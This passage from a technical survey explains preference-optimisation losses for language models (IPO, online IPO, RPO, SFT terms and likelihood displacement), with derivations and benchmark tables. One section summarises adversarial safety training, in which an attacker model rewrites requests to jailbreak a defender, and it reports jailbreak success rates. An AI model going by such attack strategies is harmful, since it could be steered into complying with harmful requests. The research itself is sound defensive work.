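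Setting $\tau=1$ would restore the intended total for ten-token responses, but no single value works for every length. Summing means that a long response needs only a tiny change per token, whereas averaging requires the same change per token at any length. Averaging may be easier to tune, but it departs from the objective that IPO is supposed to optimise. A value of $\tau$ from another project is therefore safe to reuse only if both projects treat length the same way.

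A smaller difference concerns the factor in front of the loss. Azar and colleagues multiply the squared error by $\tau$, while Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, leave this factor out of their main formula. The optimum is the same, but the first gradient at $\tau=0.1$ is ten times larger without the factor, so the same learning rate can behave very differently. With the factor, and ignoring constants, the loss is

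$$-h+\tau h^2$$

The first part pushes the two responses apart with constant force, and the second pulls the policy back towards the reference model more strongly as the margin grows.

### Online IPO

Offline IPO improves the policy against a fixed data policy, and a high win rate against that policy can be misleading. Suppose people always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the data is 80% B, 10% A, and 10% C, A has a win rate of 85% against it. With a uniform reference model and $\tau=0.1$, offline IPO would choose A 97% of the time, even though people always prefer C to A.

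Calandriello and colleagues developed an online version that avoids this. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a trained preference model judges them, and the program applies the ordinary IPO loss. As the policy changes, so does its opponent. Training stops changing the policy when

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\tau}$$

where $p(y\succ\pi)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the policy itself. In the circular example, the solution gives A, B and C equal probability.

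This condition describes a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player chooses a policy and tries to win comparisons against the other, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The team proved that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as the self-play update, in which a policy trains against a copy of itself. Online DPO does not generally have this property.

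An earlier online method, Nash-MD, seeks a similar equilibrium but takes the opponent's responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. IPO-MD draws both responses from this mixture and applies the IPO loss. The two methods have the same solution. If $\alpha$ is the reference model's share of the mixture, mixing this solution with the reference model gives the equilibrium of a game whose KL penalty is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as strong. At the larger of the two shares the team tested, 0.25, this factor is 1.33.

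The preference model also changes what the loss does on each pair. It returns a probability $q$ that one response is better, and the program weights the two possible labels by $q$ and $1-q$. The best margin for that pair is then

$$h=\frac{2q-1}{2\tau}$$

At $\tau=0.1$, the target is 3 for an 80% preference and 0.5 for a 55% preference, so the objection that IPO gives close and obvious pairs the same target no longer applies. DPO benefits too, because its best margin is finite whenever $q$ is below 1.

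Calandriello and colleagues compared online methods on news summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy, using PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO in 60.8% of comparisons and a reinforcement-learning baseline in 79.1%. It beat IPO-MD in 51.5%, which is too close to half to show a difference. Since online IPO and online DPO both learned from fresh responses with graded preferences, IPO's resistance to unanimous labels can't by itself explain its lead over DPO.

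The team also varied $\tau$. IPO and DPO performed similarly at small values, but IPO's performance fell much faster as $\tau$ increased. This agrees with the theory that $\tau$ restrains IPO more strongly than it restrains DPO, and it shows that too large a value prevents useful learning. A bounded target also does not correct errors in the preference model, so it does not by itself prevent overoptimisation.

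### IPO in adversarial safety training

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, used IPO-MD to make a model harder to manipulate. In their system, AdvGame, an attacker model rewrites requests to try to make a defender model refuse harmless ones or comply with harmful ones. Both models learn at the same time from a judge that compares pairs of responses. They trained one version with the IPO loss, one with the DPO loss and one with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses numerical scores instead of comparisons.

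The IPO and DPO versions sampled training responses from a running average of each model's recent weights, a practical substitute for the mixture in IPO-MD. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness, and higher is better. The other columns show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on three safety tests, so lower is better.

| Defender | Arena-Hard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
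|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AdvGame | 55.5 | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| IPO | 64.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| DPO | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO without averaged weights | 60.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The choice between IPO and DPO made little difference. IPO did slightly better on two tests, DPO did better on one, and they tied on HarmBench. Removing the averaged weights from the DPO version mattered far more, raising the success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that training only on the newest model's responses makes the model overfit to recent changes.

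These runs generated new responses throughout training, so the models had little opportunity to keep widening the margin on the same pair. IPO's bounded target should matter least in this situation. GRPO's weaker results are less informative about the loss, because GRPO also learned from a different kind of judgement. When the team kept the DPO loss but had the judge score each response separately, the success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%.

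## RPO: the argument that an SFT term guards against false rewards

IPO limits how far training can separate two responses that people have compared, but neither IPO nor DPO constrains responses that nobody has compared. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that an SFT term on the preferred response addresses this. Their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), adds such a term to the DPO loss. Others had already tried similar combinations, but without a theory of why they should help. Liu and colleagues derive the SFT term from a cautious rule for choosing a policy, and prove a guarantee for the result.

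### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a person preferred a to b.

Because a and b start with equal probability, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

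The loss is lowest whenever $\pi(b)$ is zero and $\pi(a)$ is positive. An optimal policy can therefore give half its probability to c, the worst response.

| Policy | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One DPO optimum | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| One IPO optimum, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.498 |
| RPO optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

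The DPO policy in the table is worse than the reference model. Its log-ratios are 0.11 for a and 1.61 for c, so at $\beta=0.1$ its implied reward for c is 0.15 higher than for a. That reward is false, and no comparison in the data contradicts it.

An SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi(a)$, is lowest when $a$ has all the probability. This is also one of DPO's optima, so it minimizes both parts of the loss, and any positive $\lambda$ leads to the last row of the table.

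IPO also leaves the probability of c unconstrained, as in the counterexample from Azar and colleagues. A small SFT term on a would fix this too. At $\tau=0.1$, the best policy would then assign 99.3% probability to a, 0.7% to b and 0% to c.

The example shows what DPO's loss permits, but training may not produce it. If each response had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the score of a, lower that of b and leave that of c unchanged. After the scores of a and b had each moved by 3, the probability of c would have fallen from 10% to about 1%. But in a language model, the probabilities of all responses depend on the same weights, so a step that makes b less likely can make c more likely, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found.

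The SFT term also cannot detect that c is bad. If the true reward of c were 2, the data would be the same and RPO would still give c no probability. RPO guards against the risk that a response nobody has judged is bad, so it will sometimes discard a good one.

### From a pessimistic reward to an SFT term

Liu and colleagues start from a principle in offline reinforcement learning called pessimism: judge each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well, then choose the policy that does best under this test. As a formula, with the prompt omitted,

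$$\max_\pi\;\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[r(y)-r(y')\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward function $r$ on the recorded preferences. The number $\eta$ (eta) sets the strength of the pessimism. A larger $\eta$ allows reward functions that fit the data less well if they make the policy look worse. The formula measures the policy's reward relative to a baseline, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, because preferences reveal only differences between rewards.

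Suppose the baseline in the example always answers a, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c, the worst reward function assigns a reward of 1 to a and 0 to the other answers. This function fits the comparison as well as any function can, and under it the policy's expected reward is 0.5 below the baseline's. The policy that always answers a is identical to the baseline, so its expected reward can't be lower under any reward function.

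This problem is hard to solve directly, since every candidate policy needs its own search for the worst reward function. Three steps simplify it.

The first is to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid under the conditions below. The problem is now to find the best policy for each reward function, and then the reward function with the lowest total.

The second step uses the exact solution of the RLHF objective. For a given $r$, the reward of the best policy $\pi_r$ minus its KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r$, where $Z_r$ is the number written $Z(x)$ earlier. This leaves

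$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r-r(y')\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r)\Big\}$$

The third step is the substitution behind DPO, $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. It turns the Bradley–Terry loss into the DPO loss. In the square brackets $\beta\log Z_r$ cancels, leaving $-\beta\log\pi_r(y')$ and a constant. The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y')\big]$$

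If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the second part is an SFT term with weight $\lambda=\eta\beta$. This term implements pessimism through imitation. Because probabilities sum to one, making the baseline's responses more likely takes probability away from all other responses, including those the data doesn't cover.

The theory allows other baselines, provided the data cover them. If the baseline is the reference model, the extra term becomes the reversed KL divergence that EXPO also uses. Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses as the baseline in their experiments. This choice adds no noticeable computation, because DPO already calculates $\log\pi(y_w)$.

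### The KL term remains

The derivation doesn't support replacing the KL penalty with an SFT term, though people sometimes cite results like this as a reason to do so. The penalty is in the first formula, and the second step depends on it. Without it, the best policy for a given reward function would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, and no $\log\pi$ term would appear. The proof also uses the penalty to show that each reward function has exactly one best policy, so the solution after the swap is also the solution before it.

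RPO's final loss still has a reference model in its DPO part, and the weight on its SFT term is proportional to $\beta$. RPO therefore adds an SFT term to implicit KL control. RRHF, PRO and the original SLiC-HF have an SFT term but no reference model, so the theorem doesn't cover them. KL control has remained standard in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL distance on generated samples as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

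The three-response example shows why KL control alone might not be enough. The bad DPO optimum has an average reward of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.86 from the reference model, while the RPO optimum has an average reward of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.80. A KL penalty would be almost the same for both, because KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved. Of all the policies that minimise the DPO loss here, the one with the smallest KL divergence assigns 82% probability to a and 18% to c. This policy is better than the reference model, although it makes c more likely.

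### Does β change only the size of a gradient?

Liu and colleagues also explain the difference between the two controls through gradients. For one pair, the gradient of the RPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]-\eta\beta\,\nabla\log\pi(y_w)$$

In the DPO part of the gradient, $\beta$ appears only in the factor before the brackets. They conclude that $\beta$ changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, while the SFT term changes the direction.

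This is correct for a single pair at a single step. It also holds for the first step of training on many pairs, because every margin $h$ is zero and every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. Later the margins differ, and $\beta$ affects the pairs' relative weights. For example, a pair with a margin of 0 has 1.05 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 10 at $\beta=0.01$, but 75 times the weight at $\beta=0.5$. Changing $\beta$ therefore changes the direction of the combined gradient.

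The setting of $\beta$ also changes where training ends, because DPO's best margin for a pair with mixed labels is inversely proportional to $\beta$. A change of scale alone would matter very little in these experiments, because the team used the AdamW optimiser, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

A narrower version of the claim holds. For any value of $\beta$, DPO computes each update from differences between a preferred and a rejected response, so changing $\beta$ cannot rule out both responses losing probability together. The SFT term separately pushes up the probability of the preferred response, and it continues to do so after DPO has fitted the pair and DPO's weight on that pair has shrunk.

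The strength of the SFT term's pull on a preferred response depends on whether the code multiplies its weight by $\beta$. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.005. Under the published formula, which includes $\beta$, the SFT pull would start at 1% of DPO's and equal it only when the policy's implied preference reached 99.5%. They appear to have used $\beta=0.01$ for their first set of models, which would put that point at a margin of about 530. If the code instead used 0.005 as the whole SFT weight, the two pulls would be equal from the start for those models.

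### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the policy that the method produces, $\hat\pi$, with any other policy $\pi$. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward and $N$ the number of preference pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+4\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}{4\sqrt N}$$

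In words, the method does almost as well as any policy that the data cover, and the possible shortfall halves when the dataset quadruples in size. The number $\iota$ (iota) grows with the variety of reward functions considered and with the confidence required. The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$.

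The number $C$ measures coverage. For a candidate reward function $r$, let $\Delta_r(y,y')$ be its error about the difference in reward between two responses. Then

$$C=\sup_r\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{data}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')^2\big]}}$$

or zero if this is negative. It is large when a reward function can be accurate on the pairs in the dataset and still badly overlook the merits of the policy $\pi$. In the three-response example, a policy that always answers c has an infinite $C$, since a function can be right about a and b and wrong about c. The theorem then promises nothing relative to that policy. For a policy that always answers a, with a as the baseline, $C$ is zero.

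This result is attractive because the data need to cover only the policy used for comparison, not every policy that training might reach. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this kind of guarantee the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning. They cite earlier work in which guarantees for ordinary DPO depend on the data covering all candidate policies.

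The bound requires both $\beta$ and $\eta$ to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. The SFT weight $\eta\beta$ therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, which makes sense because a larger dataset rules out more false rewards.

### The exponential factor

The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ makes the bound very loose. It is about 14 when $R=1$ and about 22,300 when $R=5$. Suppose $R=5$ and $C$ and $\iota$ both equal 1, which is generous for a language model. If we also ignore the KL term, guaranteeing a shortfall below 1 would require about 750 million preference pairs.

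The exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry model. A reward gap of 5 means that the better response wins 99.3% of the time, and a gap of 6 means 99.8%. Very different rewards thus produce almost identical data, so a large error in the reward function can go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues regard the exponential dependence as intrinsic to the model, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that it appears throughout the theory of RLHF, so it is not a weakness of RPO in particular.

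The proof makes the factor larger than necessary. It uses $1/(1+e^R)^2$ as a lower bound on the smallest slope of the sigmoid function between $-R$ and $R$, but the exact value is $e^R$ times larger. Using the exact value would reduce the factor at $R=5$ to about 150 and the number of pairs in the calculation above to 34,000. The factor would still grow exponentially with $R$, however, and $\iota$ would be far greater than 1 for a real network.

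Liu and colleagues extend the guarantee to new prompts. If no prompt is more than $k$ times as common in use as in training, the bound grows by at most a factor of $k$. They argue that their benchmarks roughly meet this condition because the benchmark prompts overlapped with the training prompts when they converted both to vectors of 1,536 numbers and plotted them along the two directions in which the training prompts vary most. This is weak support, because prompts that overlap in those two directions can still differ in the others.

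### The convexity condition

The bound applies directly to the original pessimistic problem. Extending it to DPO with an SFT term depends on swapping the maximum and the minimum, which requires the set of reward functions to be compact and the objective to be "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any two reward functions in the set, and any weighted average of their objective values, the set contains a single third function that does no worse than that average for every policy. A set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members meets this condition.

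The average of two reward functions that a neural network can represent is generally not one that the network can represent. In RPO the reward function is $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio, so averaging two reward functions amounts to averaging the log-probabilities of two language models. Once rescaled to sum to one, the result is a valid distribution over responses, but usually no setting of the same network's weights produces it.

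Huang and colleagues prove that, without the convexity condition, combining DPO with an SFT term does not achieve a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. They conclude that this combination is not enough to mitigate overoptimisation, and propose replacing plain KL control with a stronger penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

Their SFT term trains the model to imitate responses drawn from the reference model, which the RPO theory allows, whereas Liu and colleagues used preferred responses in their experiments. The negative result therefore doesn't directly apply to preferred responses. But the positive theorem for preferred responses relies on the same convexity condition, so neither version has a proven guarantee for real language models. The method may still work on ordinary data even though the guarantee fails in the worst case.

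Huang and colleagues mention a related result for online training, where reversing the sign of the SFT term gives a method with guarantees that need no comparable convexity condition. The reversed term pushes the policy away from the reference model's responses, which encourages it to try new ones. This makes sense online because the new responses will be judged. RPO trains offline and gets no feedback on new responses, so it has reason to push the policy toward the reference model's responses instead.

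### Two meanings of overfitting in conflict

In the three-response example, RPO's solution assigns all the probability to response a based on one person's judgement. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to prevent this, so by their standard RPO has overfitted, even though it has avoided response c, which Liu and colleagues consider the real danger.

The two groups are worried about different mistakes. Label overfitting means trusting a recorded comparison too much, while overoptimisation, in this example, means trusting a response that has no comparisons. Huang and colleagues distinguish overoptimisation from classical overfitting because it concerns counterfactuals, namely what would have happened if the policy had given an answer that the data don't cover. Collecting more votes on a against b would reduce label overfitting but would provide no information about c.

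IPO's bounded target addresses only label overfitting. RPO's SFT term guards against c but slightly worsens label overfitting, because it keeps pulling the policy towards a after DPO has fitted the pair. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which IPO's quality declined much like DPO's when the policy moved far from the reference model, and treats this as surprising given IPO's theoretical guarantees. The decline is less surprising if those guarantees concern labels and it comes from responses outside the data.

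The example also shows what each method risks when the label is misleading. With true rewards of 1 and 0.5, the Bradley–Terry model implies that a single judge would prefer b 38% of the time. The table gives the average true reward after training on each possible label. In the IPO column, $\tau$ is 1 and a very small SFT term on the winner has removed c.

| Recorded winner | Chance | RPO | IPO with a small SFT term |
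|---|---|---|---|
| a | 62% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| b | 38% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.76 |

When the label is misleading, RPO ends up below the reference model's 0.675, while the IPO version stays just above it. RPO still earns a higher reward on average, which is what its theorem concerns, so by that criterion its extreme policy is worth the risk. A developer who cares more about the worst outcomes, or about variety, might prefer the IPO version. Hu and colleagues call a policy that puts all its probability on one response degenerate, even when that response is the best.

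The conflict also comes partly from a difference between the theorem and the method used in practice. The theorem limits rewards to the range from 0 to $R$, which limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. With $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, the pessimistic solution to the example puts 69% on a, 25% on b and 6% on c, so KL control still has a visible effect. At $\beta=0.1$, it puts more than 99.99% on a. The practical loss drops the limit on rewards, so its optimum puts 100% on a at any $\beta$. A developer could restore some of the limit on the policy's movement by bounding the margin, as IPO does, and keeping the SFT term. Even then, in the exact solution, any SFT weight above zero drives the probability of c to zero, whatever probability the reference model gave it.

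### The Zephyr experiments

Liu and colleagues tested RPO in 2024 by retraining two open Zephyr chat models, each with about seven billion parameters. The first started from Mistral-7B, was fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then learned preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts. The second started from Gemma-7B and used a mixture of about 7,000 preference pairs. For each model, they ran DPO and RPO with the same $\beta$, batch size and learning rate.

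During training, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell steadily under DPO but stayed clearly higher under RPO. Liu and colleagues read the fall as a sign of overoptimisation, reasoning that a falsely high reward for one response takes probability from the others. But such a fall, known as likelihood displacement, can also be harmless. The SFT term raises this log-probability directly, so the higher values under RPO confirm that the term works as designed but don't show that the policy's answers improved.

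For that, the team asked GPT-4 to compare responses to held-out prompts from each preference dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won.

| Comparison | Mistral-based | Gemma-based |
|---|---|---|
| RPO against reference model | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| DPO against reference model | 77.3 | 67.3 |
| RPO against DPO | 56.0 | 54.0 |

Each result is based on 150 prompts, so the direct comparisons have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and neither shows a reliable advantage. The team started with 200 prompts and discarded those for which GPT-4 gave an unusable verdict.

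They also used two public benchmarks. MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, and a second version of the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The released models are the official Zephyr versions, which their developers had trained with DPO.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected |
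|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based, reference | 5.09 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| Mistral-based, released | 7.20 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| Mistral-based, DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| Mistral-based, RPO | 7.38 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Gemma-based, reference | 7.27 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| Gemma-based, released | 7.72 | 14.78 | 12.14 |
| Gemma-based, DPO | 7.69 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Gemma-based, RPO | 7.92 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

RPO scored highest in every column, but mostly by small margins. On the Gemma-based model, its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was less than 0.2 points. On the Mistral-based model, its length-controlled lead was 2.1 points, but the team's own plain DPO model and the released one differed by 8 points, so details of the training run mattered more than the SFT term.

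For mathematics, reasoning and code, the team trained the Gemma-based model again with different software. This version averaged the SFT term over the tokens of the response and gave it a weight of 0.2. For a 200-token response, that equals a weight of 0.001 on the total log-probability.

| Benchmark | Reference | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| ARC, easy (science questions) | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
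| ARC, challenge | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| MBPP, stricter tests | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

The gain on GSM8K is the most informative, because DPO had left the score unchanged and RPO raised it by 4.5 points. GSM8K problems have correct answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the difference. RPO may have done better because imitating good worked solutions teaches the model something that comparing them doesn't. If so, the SFT term would help even if there were no false rewards to guard against.

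None of these experiments tests an SFT term against stronger KL control. The team used the same $\beta$ for both methods and never tried DPO with a larger value, so tuning $\beta$ might have given DPO some of RPO's improvement. They also had no independent measure of true reward to plot against the implied reward over training, the comparison Gao and colleagues used to detect overoptimisation.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) used DPO with an SFT term as a baseline and tried SFT weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The baseline scored best on AlpacaEval 2 at 0.03, where the SFT part of the loss started at about 6% of the DPO part. At 0.5, the two parts were about equal when training began. Since the DPO loss always starts at 0.69, the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible only if it was averaged over tokens.

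## SFT terms in practice: keeping the preferred response likely

Developers often add an SFT term to DPO to counter likelihood displacement, which is a simpler reason than the one RPO's theory gives. In one experiment, the SFT term raised accuracy by 11 points. In others, it lowered accuracy or helped less than removing some of the training pairs.

### How both responses can lose probability

Displacement can occur even with a small dataset and short responses. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and dispreferred answers were each one token long. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

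| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Forms of No and Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Forms of No and Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
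| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Forms of Sure, and Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to another form of the same answer, such as lower-case "yes", but some of it went to the opposite answer when their meanings were similar.

The reason lies in how a language model computes probabilities. It turns the text so far into a vector $\mathbf{h}$, called a hidden embedding, and scores each token $z$ by the product of $\mathbf{h}$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. For one-token responses, the difference in log-probability is

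$$\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)=\mathbf{h}\cdot(W_{y_w}-W_{y_l})$$

To widen this difference, training moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This also changes the score of every other token, and it raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point in that direction the most. If the two answers are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common, including the meaning the developer wanted to reinforce.

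Suppose each vector is a single number: +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. As $\mathbf{h}$ increases, the score of No falls, the score of Never falls twice as fast, and the score of Yes rises.

| Increase in $\mathbf{h}$ | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
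| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 |

By the last row, the margin has grown by 2 and the DPO loss at $\beta=0.1$ has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60, yet the model now usually answers Yes. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the score of No, so the result depends on which effect is larger.

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues found that it can occur without any of these. More data can still make it worse, for example when one prompt's preferred response is another prompt's rejected response.

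### Which pairs cause it

For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings along the preferred and rejected responses. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The team ranked the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each set. The preferred responses lost more log-probability in the higher-scoring sets and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring set.

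The DPO-Positive paper, which introduced a DPO variant meant to keep preferred responses from becoming less likely, had suggested a simpler cause of this displacement, namely that the preferred and rejected responses differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues ranked the same dataset by edit distance and found that it did not predict displacement, since preferred responses became more likely at almost every level of similarity. Near-identical wording may still matter in other datasets, but two refusals can have very similar hidden embeddings even when they share few words.

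The score also depends on response length. Almost all products of hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response raises the score by adding more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-adjusted version when filtering data.

Shared tokens cause a related problem. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training became unstable when the DPO loss included formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response. Some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer, and others stopped abruptly. Meta's explanation is that DPO has to make such a token more likely in the preferred response and less likely in the rejected one. Tokens in a shared opening cancel out of the margin, so the conflict arises only when the same token appears after the two responses diverge. Meta removed the formatting tokens from the DPO loss.

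### The gradient explanation

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give a different account, based on the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi(y_l)}{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\partial\pi(y_w)}=-\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

As the rejected response approaches zero probability, the gradient on it becomes very large and the gradient on the preferred response vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up suppressing bad responses without improving good ones. The preferred response then becomes less likely too, because it shares tokens and patterns with the rejected one, and the lost probability goes to unseen responses.

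The formula is correct but makes the imbalance look larger than it is. DPO's gradients on the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, and in their own token-level analysis, Yan and colleagues find gradients of similar size for the two responses. They also argue that reward models avoid the problem because the gradients on the two rewards are balanced, but DPO's gradients on its implied rewards are balanced in the same way. The important difference is that a reward model's scores can all fall together without harm, because nobody samples text from it, whereas lowering a policy's log-probabilities on some responses must make other responses more likely.

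Their simulation is better evidence. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first but later lost it, while the probability of the rejected responses approached zero and that of the two unseen responses rose. The decline came after many passes over the same pairs, whereas DPO training on a language model often makes only one. The problem was mildest when both responses in a pair were initially likely, because the rejected response then took longer to approach zero.

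Yan and colleagues offer two remedies, an SFT term and Flex-DPO. Flex-DPO gives the rejected response a smaller $\beta$ than the preferred one, so that training lowers its probability less. With $\beta$ set to 0.08 for the rejected response and 0.1 for the preferred one, Flex-DPO solved 30.1% of a set of competition problems with full marks, compared with 29.9% for DPO, which is not a detectable difference. The team tested the SFT term only in the simulation.

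### Reasoning with and without the term

The strongest evidence for an SFT term comes from Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and trained it to solve problems step by step. For each GSM8K problem, the model wrote 30 solutions. The team paired solutions that reached the correct answer with solutions that did not, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, and trained on

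$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The new model then generated solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference model. The method is called Iterative RPO, and its loss has the same form as that of Liu and colleagues' RPO, but here the R stands for "reasoning". Pang and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and chose 1.

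The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions, and MATH has competition math problems. All the trained models except the last used one round of data.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on preferred solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
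| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, final round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, adding the SFT term to the DPO loss raised accuracy by 11.3 points in the first round. Running a separate SFT stage on the same solutions before DPO instead gave slightly lower accuracy than DPO alone. When the loss included the SFT term, the model scored 73.1% with or without the separate SFT stage.

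When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on correct GSM8K solutions, incorrect solutions also became more likely, because the two look alike. DPO with the SFT term made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

On MATH, however, DPO with the SFT term beat plain DPO by 5.3 points but beat plain imitation by only 0.9, which could be chance. The term cannot have helped there by preventing displacement, because the correct solutions' log-probabilities rose slightly under plain DPO. Most of the gain probably came from imitating correct solutions, which plain DPO does only indirectly.

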